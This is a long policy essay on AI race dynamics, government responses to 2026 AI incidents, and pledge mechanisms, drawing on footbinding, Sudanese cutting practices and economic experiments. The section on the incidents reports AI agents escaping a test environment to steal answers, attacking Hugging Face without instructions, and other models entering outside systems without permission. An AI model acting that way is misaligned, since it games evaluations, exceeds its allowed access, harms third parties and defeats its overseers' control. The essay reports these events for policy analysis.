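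A company's statements about its motives cannot settle the matter, because players in either game would say they are willing to slow down if the others do. The evidence has to come from what a company does once it is confident that its rivals are holding back. This autumn offered a rough test. After OpenAI had paused some of its work and shelved a model, Anthropic released a record-breaking one, so it may have been taking advantage of the pause. But it also postponed its next training run that same month, which suggests it was willing to slow down too. Both inferences are weak, because Anthropic had probably done most of the work on its November model before OpenAI's setback, and the setback was not a commitment Anthropic could rely on.

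Real companies can also choose how cautious to be, as the teams in the race model do. Each will then take the precautions that are worthwhile for the company itself and leave out those that mainly benefit everyone else. A six-week delay, a shelved model, a few evaluators and the absence of anything larger all fit this very well. The record therefore contradicts the claim that insiders cannot act alone at all, but it supports the weaker claim that they do much less alone than they say the danger requires.

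Honest disagreement would explain some of the gap. Hubinger, Amodei and Lifland all take the risk of catastrophe seriously, but Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, while Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. An executive who expects a year or two of extra work to be enough has no reason to accept a ten-year delay, even without competitors. Disagreement explains what happened in 2023 better than either game does. It also fits the change in September 2026, when the companies' commercial incentives were much the same but a striking incident and faster progress had given their leaders new reasons to worry.

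The remaining explanation is that talk of danger serves the companies' interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the writer Dave Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but argues that his commercial ambition is stronger. Karpf writes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public, and that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was already winning. Altman, by contrast, had said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. Karpf also doubts that evaluators without government backing could restrain a company with so much money at stake.

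What companies do in private gives this view some support. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in Congress that would have overridden some state laws on AI. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that it might have been worse than no bill. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety, listed nine actions that he thought contradicted the company's words, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and the withdrawal of its promise to pause. Another was a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which is hard to reconcile with what Amodei wrote a month later.

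Mowshowitz reproduced Amodei's long reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the items better, including the comment and the bill, but said the spending on computers was ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. He answered with his own list of Anthropic's actions, including strict filters on biology, refusing to sell to Chinese companies and supporting a Californian safety law when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz agreed that these were significant sacrifices, though he thought other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

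Two further facts count against pure self-interest as the motive. Shares in AI companies fell in the days after the essay, when Anthropic was about to sell its own. The waiting period Amodei proposes would also apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would restrict the leading company most. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would probably have proposed a different rule. But Anthropic's shares still sold extremely well, so its warnings cannot have cost it much.

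Offering the companies an agreement with outside inspection and heavy penalties for going too fast could help separate these explanations. Companies caught in either game should want to sign, because all of them do better when all are careful. A company that privately thinks the risk is small, or that uses it mainly for publicity, would try to weaken the terms. Internal forecasts would help tell those two apart, because a sincere sceptic's private estimate of the danger should match its public one, while a company that exaggerates for publicity should have a lower estimate in its files. Regulators can demand such files, and companies that sell shares face legal penalties for misleading investors about risks.

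An agreement with inspections but no penalties would be the best way to test whether AI companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors confirmed that every company was complying, the companies would keep complying in a stag hunt but start to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has tried this. Based on the existing evidence, the companies are probably not just pretending to want a slowdown, and honest disagreement matters, but the evidence doesn't show whether trust alone would be enough to keep them complying.

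Anthropic's delay gives its competitors a small chance to supply some of that evidence before the end of January. They would first need someone other than Anthropic to confirm that the delay is real. If they then postponed their own training runs without a law requiring it, mistrust would look like the main obstacle. If they instead used the six weeks to move ahead, the companies would probably need an agreement with penalties.

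## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

When competing companies cannot count on one another to slow down, a government can set rules for all of them. Governments rarely do this without a prompt. They got one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the American model-sharing platform Hugging Face without instructions to do so. The responses since then include a voluntary accord, a planned hotline, subpoenas and three serious bills in the US Congress, none of which has passed. Five months is a short record, but it is enough to check some of the definite predictions people had made about how society would react to a visible danger from AI.

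### The attack and what followed it

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model. The models had been taking a test and broke out of the test environment to steal the answers. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that they carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case in which AI agents planned and completed such an attack by themselves.

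OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million of computing power for building defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

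Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. In August, Meta said that one of its models had reached beyond a test environment. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks began. If the report is right, those warnings were ignored much like the memo about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

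These incidents qualify as a focusing event because they were sudden and confirmed a danger that specialists had described for years. They were a weak one, though, because nobody died and the theft of a set of test answers left little to photograph. In the week after OpenAI's disclosure, Platformer complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what it meant. The attack first worried insiders, who then alarmed everyone else. Most of the political response came in September, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest and the heads of the leading companies had called for a slowdown.

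Some of the change had begun before July. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had asked developers to evaluate the safety of their models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that his administration spent its first year dismantling Biden's safety efforts, but that by May 2026 the growing abilities of the newest models had led it to seek an agreement with the companies. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking them for early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that he had first weakened the order by cutting the voluntary review from 90 days to 30. The incidents therefore explain only part of what governments did in the autumn, and nobody can say how much.

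### Which responses bind anyone

| Response | Legally binding? | Who can enforce it | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | No | Nobody | Auditors hired by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| US-China incident channel, agreed in September | No | Nobody | Talks due in November |
| US Federal Trade Commission subpoenas, confirmed in October | Yes | The commission, through the courts | No public deadline |
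| Investigations under the EU's AI Act | Yes | European Commission | Could open in December |
| Bills before Congress | If passed | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | For the strictest bill, mostly 18 months after passage |
| Chinese AI legislation | If passed | Chinese authorities | No date announced |
| Paris Call, 9 November | No | Nobody | None |
| UN Secretary-General's request, 23 November | No | Nobody | A global framework by November 2027 |

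The subpoenas and the planned European investigations both rely on laws passed before the attack. The Federal Trade Commission has long been able to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, and the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024.

### The White House accord

Trump at first resisted the calls for a slowdown. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported in mid-September that his administration favoured a light touch and did not want to lose its lead over China. Two weeks later he hosted the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, along with OpenAI's president, and they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.)

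The accord asks companies that build the most capable models for four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that keep it from entering other systems;
2. a team inside the company that checks whether those controls work;
3. an outside auditor who checks the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

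Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Vice President JD Vance praised the preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

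Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies already followed several of these practices. OpenAI had internal controls in July, and its model got past one of them. The accord is also narrow, as responses to disasters often are. It deals directly with models that break into other systems, which had just happened, but does not cover the speed of development, which the companies' leaders had been warning about.

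The outside auditor is the most promising of the four layers, but the company chooses the auditor, and the findings go to the company's own board. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, whom Huamani and Chan interviewed about a similar proposal, said that such audits would be "company-controlled" until the companies made firm, public commitments. There is good evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat that this control matters. Factories there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with 473 of these factories. For about half of the factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had a second team recheck some of the readings. They found, in a study published in 2013, that these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and that the factories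 they audited cut their pollution. The AI companies could adopt the same arrangement without a new law.

The administration has since put some pressure on the signatories. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has no legal authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), but it told the companies to report incidents and started work on a 120-day timetable that ends in February (Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* describes its first meeting). In early December it got each company to agree to hire an auditor, form its internal team and announce a schedule for its technical controls by the end of the month. By 31 January each should have minimum standards in place and "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. But the companies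 have set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

A promise to the White House may be harder to break than its legal status suggests, because the government buys from these companies, controls their exports and can investigate them. But that pressure depends on what the current administration wants, and this administration has already shown how quickly a new president can cancel a predecessor's policy.

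### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would replace these promises with law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up official evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the loosest of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards.

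The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the bills, and the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to outsiders, as happened to Hugging Face. It would also let the regulator make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Companies in a prisoner's dilemma need this kind of outside enforcement, and it would apply to every American company at once.

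None of the bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost immediately. At the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before.

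### Investigations in Washington and Brussels

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The commission wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, CBS News reported. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. The companies have to comply or fight the demands in court. The commission protects consumers, so it can punish a company for misleading customers about safety, but it has no general power to make companies develop AI more slowly. It may help most by obtaining the companies' private estimates of the danger.

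The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers models still being tested. The attack on Hugging Face also happened about two weeks before the new powers began, which could complicate a case.

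A fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover equals about 11 days of sales. A company that expected to gain more than that by releasing a model early could do so and pay the fine. Losing access to the European market would cost it far more, so the Commission's power to restrict sales is the one likely to change a company's behaviour.

### The hotline and other international steps

The American and Chinese presidents met in Washington in late September. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But the two governments said they would hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both.

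Putting this into practice has been slow. On 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still spoke of the channel as something he hoped to build, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Six days later, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Bessent said that Trump and Xi, at their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

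A hotline could have mattered a great deal if OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of an American one. China's government would have wanted to know whether the United States had ordered the attack. An American official could have called to say it was an accident, but an official whose government had ordered it would say the same, just as dishonest sellers in Akerlof's car market make the same claims as honest ones. The call helps only if the two sides have already learned to believe each other, which is a reason to hold regular talks even when there is little to discuss. The Moscow-Washington hotline, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, did not limit either side's weapons, and the first treaty that did came nine years later.

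China may also pass its own law. Since 2023 it has made companies register many AI services before offering them to the public, mainly to control the content they produce. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life, ifeng reported. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that a runaway increase in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The essay is not binding, but it weakens the common American argument that restraint is pointless because China does not take the danger seriously.

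The broader efforts are weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings of serious incidents, but The Next Web reported that they set no deadlines or common limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. His term ends this month, so his successor will have to pursue it. Trump had already told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

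### What people had predicted

In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert gave the name "sleepwalk bias" to the common mistake of predicting disasters as though nobody will do anything to prevent them. Marx expected the ruling classes to let a revolution come, and some forecasters expected the "millennium bug" to cripple the world's computers in 2000, but in both cases people saw the danger and acted. Schubert suggested two reasons for the mistake. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and many predictions are warnings that the people making them hope will prove false.

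Suppose a danger has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster if everyone ignores it, and a strong response would cut that to 5 per cent. If there is an 80 per cent chance of such a response, the true risk is 14 per cent, but a forecaster who forgets the response will put it at 50 per cent. If a response is just as likely but weak, cutting the risk only to 40 per cent, the true risk is 42 per cent and the same forecast is too high by only 8 percentage points. An accurate forecast therefore depends as much on how well people respond as on whether they respond.

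Matthew Barnett, the writer who challenged Yudkowsky's account of Japan, applied similar reasoning to AI in November 2023. In "My thoughts on the social response to AI risk", he argued that many stories of AI catastrophe wrongly assumed that society would notice the danger too late or do little about it. He expected society to give AI roughly the attention and care it deserved, and he thought substantial regulation would come even without more campaigning. His main evidence was Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days earlier. He therefore urged people worried about AI to work on improving regulation rather than on getting it passed.

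Yudkowsky had predicted nearly the opposite in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017). He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two actors in the room ignored it. A fire alarm creates common knowledge of the danger, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argued that nothing would do the same for advanced AI, and that people would keep looking to each other for permission to worry. Krakovna drew a similar lesson from the pandemic, in which governments had wasted the warnings they were given.

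Schubert and Barnett were right that people would notice. Within a few months of an attack that hurt nobody, the president's officials were setting deadlines for AI companies, the American and Chinese leaders were discussing AI incidents, and members of Congress had drafted a bill that would let a regulator limit the pace of AI progress. A story of AI catastrophe in which no government pays attention until the end now looks implausible. Together, the incidents and the statements from company leaders came close to being the fire alarm Yudkowsky described, because they made it respectable to say in public that AI might be moving too fast.

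Barnett's prediction about regulation has been less accurate. Within 15 months, Trump had cancelled the order that Barnett relied on, and America's main response to the incidents has been an agreement that companies can break without penalty. The European Union and California can fine developers of the most capable models for breaking safety rules, but they passed those laws before the incidents. Barnett's advice has held up better, because several American bills already exist and differ so much in strength that people who want a safer outcome have good reason to argue about their contents.

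The pessimists have so far been right that governments would choose the least demanding measures first. The accord mostly asks companies for things they already did or had offered to do, and the international statements don't require anyone to slow down. Industry opposition, the usual explanation for weak rules, only partly explains this outcome, because several of the companies' leaders asked for limits on the pace of progress and the president resisted. He could have had the support of many of them if he had wanted a stricter agreement.

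It is too early to call the response a failure. The White House accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, while the Montreal Protocol came 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole. If a binding law follows by late 2028, governments will have acted about as quickly as they did on CFCs. That was fast enough for the ozone layer, which was changing slowly, but several people building AI doubt that they have two years.

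## Pledges that bind only if others join: from footbinding to AI

Several heads of AI companies say they want to slow down together, but no law requires them to. One possible remedy is an assurance contract, a pledge that binds its signers only if enough others sign, so that none of them has to hold back alone. The classic example of a pledge ending a bad custom is footbinding in China, which families practised for a thousand years and then gave up within about a generation.

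When a girl was about six, her mother bent the four smaller toes under the foot and bandaged it tightly, day and night, to produce a foot about four inches long. Binding was extremely painful, left women barely able to walk, and killed perhaps one girl in ten. Some parents opposed it but did it anyway so that their daughters could marry. The Manchu emperors banned it in 1665, with harsh penalties, and again in 1847, without success. Yet in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919, according to the political theorist Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*. (These figures presumably describe girls of the age for binding, since older women's feet could not recover.)

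### How a pledge could change a marriage market

Mackie argues that footbinding was a convention no family could leave by itself. As long as men's families expected brides to have bound feet, parents who refused to bind risked leaving a daughter unmarried. In 1874 missionaries founded a society for their Chinese converts and borrowed the idea of a pledge from the American campaign against alcohol. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons ensured that there would be husbands for the daughters, so parents could keep the promise about daughters. A Chinese-run society, with headquarters in Shanghai from 1897, eventually had 300,000 members.

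An invented example shows how such a society could change everyone's behaviour. Suppose a family can marry its children into 100 other families. Natural feet are healthier, but a girl who has them finds a husband easily only if many other families have given up binding too. The campaigners also teach people about the harm of binding. Their teaching makes natural feet seem 4 points better and bound feet 4 points worse.

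| Other families that have stopped binding | Bind | Don't bind | Bind, after the campaign | Don't bind, after the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 | −4 | −16 |
| 30 | 3 | −5 | −1 | −1 |
| 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 6 | 34 |

Before the campaign, the payoff to a family that stops binding alone drops from 0 to −20. If slightly more than 40 families form a society and stop together, each is better off than when everybody was binding. But until more than 50 others have stopped, a member would do better still by secretly binding a daughter's feet. In this example, as in Mackie's own diagram, the temptation to break the pledge lasts until this second threshold, although he writes that it disappears once the society is big enough to benefit its members. Family honour therefore has to hold the society together in the meantime. The campaign then lowers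 the second threshold from 50 to 30. The society is already bigger than that, so families outside it now do better by giving up binding too, and the whole market changes.

The 300,000 members were less than 0.1 per cent of China's population. They could have had this effect only if they were concentrated in particular marriage markets, which then influenced neighbouring ones.

A rival explanation is that footbinding ended because it was no longer economically useful. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (2018) draws on interviews with more than 7,600 elderly women from inland provinces. Those who had done handicraft work as girls, especially for sale, were more likely to have had their feet bound, perhaps because binding kept girls sitting at their spinning. Cheap factory thread would have removed that reason for binding. The study also cites earlier findings that binding made no significant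 difference to whether or how well most of these women married, although women still believed it did. If families gave up binding while they still thought it helped a daughter marry, a change in marriage expectations cannot have persuaded them to stop.

These interviews do not rule out Mackie's account, since very few of the women came from educated families and the researchers asked about government bans, not pledges. Footbinding ended decades earlier in coastal cities, where the societies had their headquarters. But textile mills were opening in those cities at about the same time, so the two causes are hard to separate. The pledges probably helped, but the speed of the change does not prove that they caused it.

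### A test in Sudan

Mackie predicted that pledges would also help end female genital cutting in Africa, which families likewise defended as necessary for marriage. In 1998 he learned that villagers in Senegal had invented a similar pledge without knowing of his article. Development agencies later spent millions of dollars a year on programmes in which families publicly declare together that they will stop.

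*Female genital cutting without a cutting norm* (Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) tested the theory behind these programmes. In the paper's model, a marriage is worth *b* to a family, cutting a daughter costs *c*, and a marriage succeeds only if both families follow the same practice. A family then does better by cutting if the share of families who cut is above (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*). If a marriage is worth 10 and cutting costs 2, the tipping point is 60 per cent. Above it every family ends up cutting and below it none does, so communities should have rates close to either zero or 100 per cent.

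The researchers studied about 2,300 girls starting primary school in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Because parents might not answer truthfully, the team looked for other evidence. Families put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the girls' feet, and doctors asked each girl during a routine examination whether she had been "purified", the local term for cut. One community had a cutting rate of 100 per cent. Rates in the others were spread between the extremes, with no gap between communities that cut and communities that did not. A separate test of 2,260 adults' unconscious attitudes also found a continuous range of views instead of two distinct groups.

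Some families cared about matching, since in every community some adults said they would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice. A girl whose parents had her cut after she started school would also count as uncut, which could hide some of a real gap. But Efferson and colleagues make a strong case that these families were not all trapped by one another's expectations. Many had private reasons, such as religion or ideas about femininity. Vogt warned in a University of Zurich article that a public declaration may attract only families who were already inclined to stop.

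A pledge to slow AI could likewise attract only the companies that already wanted to.

### Paying people to sign

The economist Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that needs a dike against a flood to explain what an ordinary assurance contract can and cannot do. A resident who helps build the dike gains 900 if the others help and loses 100 if they don't. A resident who stays at home gains 950 if the others build it and nothing if they don't. Staying at home is better whether or not the others help, so nobody builds the dike.

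Now suppose the mayor announces that work will start only if everyone agrees to help. Nobody can waste effort on an unfinished dike, and nobody can leave the work to others, because a single refusal stops it. Everyone agreeing is now an equilibrium, but so is nobody agreeing. A resident who expects someone else to refuse gains nothing by agreeing, so even a small inconvenience, such as walking to the town hall, may be enough to deter them.

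Tabarrok's solution is a dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays the signers if too few people sign. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) has an example with ten people who would each gain $100 from a project that costs $800. If all ten sign, each pays $80. If anyone refuses, the project is cancelled and the organiser gives each signer a bonus, say $5.

| What the other nine do | Sign | Refuse |
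|---|---|---|
| All sign | $20 | $0 |
| At least one refuses | $5 | $0 |

Signing is now the best choice whatever a person expects the others to do. Someone who expects too few others to sign will sign to collect the $5, and since everyone else has the same reason to sign, the organiser never has to pay it. The organiser can even make a profit by charging $90 each, because the ten people would then pay $900 for the $800 project and each would still gain $10.

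The guarantee depends on the contract requiring every signature. If nine of the ten are enough, and each signer pays $90, a person who expects the other nine to sign gains $100 by refusing and $10 by signing. Tabarrok shows that just enough people may still sign, but each would prefer to be the one who doesn't sign.

The organiser also has to know roughly what the project is worth to people. Tabarrok considered a large group in which each person's value is private and equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. He found that the contract that earns the organiser the most succeeds only about half the time, even if the project costs nothing to carry out. An online essay, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that this uncertainty will usually prevent such contracts from raising much money. The uncertainty would matter for AI too, because outsiders do not know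 how much a slowdown is worth to each company.

### What experiments have found

Bonuses do help in the laboratory. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) put students in groups of ten and gave each student a private value of between 20 and 100 points for a project that needed 300. The students had two minutes to pledge, could see the total rise, and got their pledges back if the total fell short.

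Without a bonus, groups funded 43.5 per cent of the projects, although every project was worth far more than it cost. When students also received 20 per cent of their pledge if the project failed, the success rate was 60.5 per cent. When only pledges made in the first minute earned the bonus, it was 67 per cent, though the difference between the two bonus schemes could have been due to chance. The early bonus cost the organiser less. About a third of projects still failed, because a group could reach the target without everyone's help and some members waited for others to pay.

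Tabarrok summed up this work on Marginal Revolution with the words "they work!" (*Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, August 2026). However, he invented these contracts, and a student with a few dollars at stake is very different from a company with billions. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2025) finds that offering a refund bonus can also show that a project is good, since an organiser who expects the project to fail would expect to pay the bonus.

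Other experiments tested whether a temporary reward can free a group that is already stuck. In a 2006 study, the economists Jordi Brandts and David Cooper put people in groups of four, in which everyone's pay depended on whoever worked least. Each hour of work cost a member 5 points and at first earned everyone 6 points, but only if all four worked that hour. A member who worked ten extra hours therefore gained 10 points if the others did the same and lost 50 if anyone didn't. The extra work was worth the risk only if a member was more than 83 per cent sure that all the others would do it too, and most groups ended up working very little.

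Brandts and Cooper then raised the reward. At 10 points an hour, a member has to be only 50 per cent sure that the others will work hard too. Groups worked harder, and a small increase helped about as much as a large one. When the researchers later cut the reward, most groups that had improved kept working hard, because by then the members trusted one another. A temporary subsidy for caution could work the same way if AI companies are in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would go back to racing as soon as it ended.

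A determined minority can also change a convention. Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) paid members of online groups, who met in pairs, for giving the same name to a picture of a face. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one. Groups switched when these people made up about a quarter of the members, but not when there were fewer. The other members lost nothing by preferring the new name, though, whereas a company loses revenue by slowing down. One careless company could also undo the caution of the rest, so a quarter of the industry would not be enough.

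James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021) found that groups often keep a norm after it has become harmful. Members chose between two options and paid a penalty if they did not match the people they met. Their preferences gradually shifted towards the option that the group was not using, but many groups never switched. This happened even when members set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. In 96 per cent of cases, a threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would change. Most groups changed when the researchers helped members understand that the others would benefit too. This supports Schulman's hope that the AI employees' statement would help by creating common knowledge.

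### What each AI proposal would change

Suppose the five firms in the earlier example are offered a pledge to be careful that takes effect only if all five sign. A firm that signs gets 10 points if the others sign too. If any rival refuses, the pledge doesn't take effect, and the firm can still go fast and get 6. Signing therefore doesn't expose a firm to the risk of being careful alone and getting 0, so it no longer needs to be 88 per cent sure that each rival will be careful. A government could also offer a bonus, such as preference in public contracts, to firms that sign if the pledge fails. If the bonus were worth 1 point, a firm would gain by signing even if it expected a rival to refuse.

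Firms will sign a conditional pledge even in the prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that refuses ends the pledge for everybody, including itself. But once the pledge is in force, a firm that secretly breaks it gets a payoff of 12 instead of 10. Companies would also have to specify which rivals must join and exactly what everyone would stop doing, and their executives have not done this in their public statements.

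Evaluators inside the companies would reduce the uncertainty about cheating. Amodei calls them the key to making any promise about pace verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would examine training as well as finished models, which matters because a company could break a promise to slow down long before it released anything. Inspection deters cheating only if companies that get caught face a penalty. If cheating gains a firm 2 points and the penalty is 5, evaluators have to catch more than 40 per cent of cheats. Without a penalty, they can only alert the other firms to the cheating, so that those firms can stop being careful too.

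Antitrust protection would remove a legal risk of agreeing to slow down. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and in serious cases companies face fines of up to $100 million and executives can go to prison. Customers can also sue for three times their losses. In the example, each of the five firms gets 10 points if all are careful and 6 if all are fast, so an expected legal penalty of more than 4 points per firm would make a joint slowdown worse for them than the race. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. According to Huamani and Chan, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, because companies can usually share safety methods freely, while a joint limit on how fast their products improve looks much more like a cartel.

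A speed limit on AI that improves itself would reduce the reward for getting ahead. A company with a better model can use it immediately to help build the next one, so a small lead can grow. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model this way, and that a government agency be able to lengthen the wait. Companies could still sell the model in the meantime, so the rule would cost them much less than a pause.

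It would also gain less time. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The delay is short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. It is longer than the wait itself because each later model would be developed with help from slightly older models, and these losses add up. The two estimates are not independent, since both use forecasting models from Lifland's group. Lifland also generously assumed that the rule would cover even small improvements. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, whereas Amodei has written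 that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Lifland prefers to limit the computing power companies use for AI research, while Amodei prefers to block models that become dangerously capable without matching improvements in safety. A limit on computing power is easier to check, because inspectors can measure computing power without judging how dangerous a model is. But it would hold back harmless research, and companies could partly make up for the limit with more efficient methods.

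### Agreements between countries

An American slowdown can last only as long as the country's lead unless China slows down too. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He described four levels of international agreement, from easiest to hardest, according to Huamani and Chan:

1. a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
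2. tests of new models before release, perhaps through a global standards body;
3. a speed limit on AI that improves itself;
4. a substantial limit on the overall rate of progress, or even a pause.

The order roughly follows how much a country could gain by cheating. Neither the United States nor China benefits if terrorists can use AI to design a virus, so neither has much reason to break a ban on that use. Under a full pause, a secret programme could give one country a decisive lead. Amodei argues that countries would give up little strategic advantage by accepting a speed limit, and compares it to treaties that capped the number of nuclear missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

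Lifland and his colleagues would have the United States pause early, before China does, to gain time and show that it is serious about negotiating a long slowdown. If China insisted on racing, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down by other means. Pausing first is a more convincing signal than a speech, because a country that only wanted to win would not give up part of its lead. It also limits the loss if China does not respond, provided that America resumes in time. But political and commercial pressure might make America resume too early, and China could see the offer as an attempt to preserve an American advantage.

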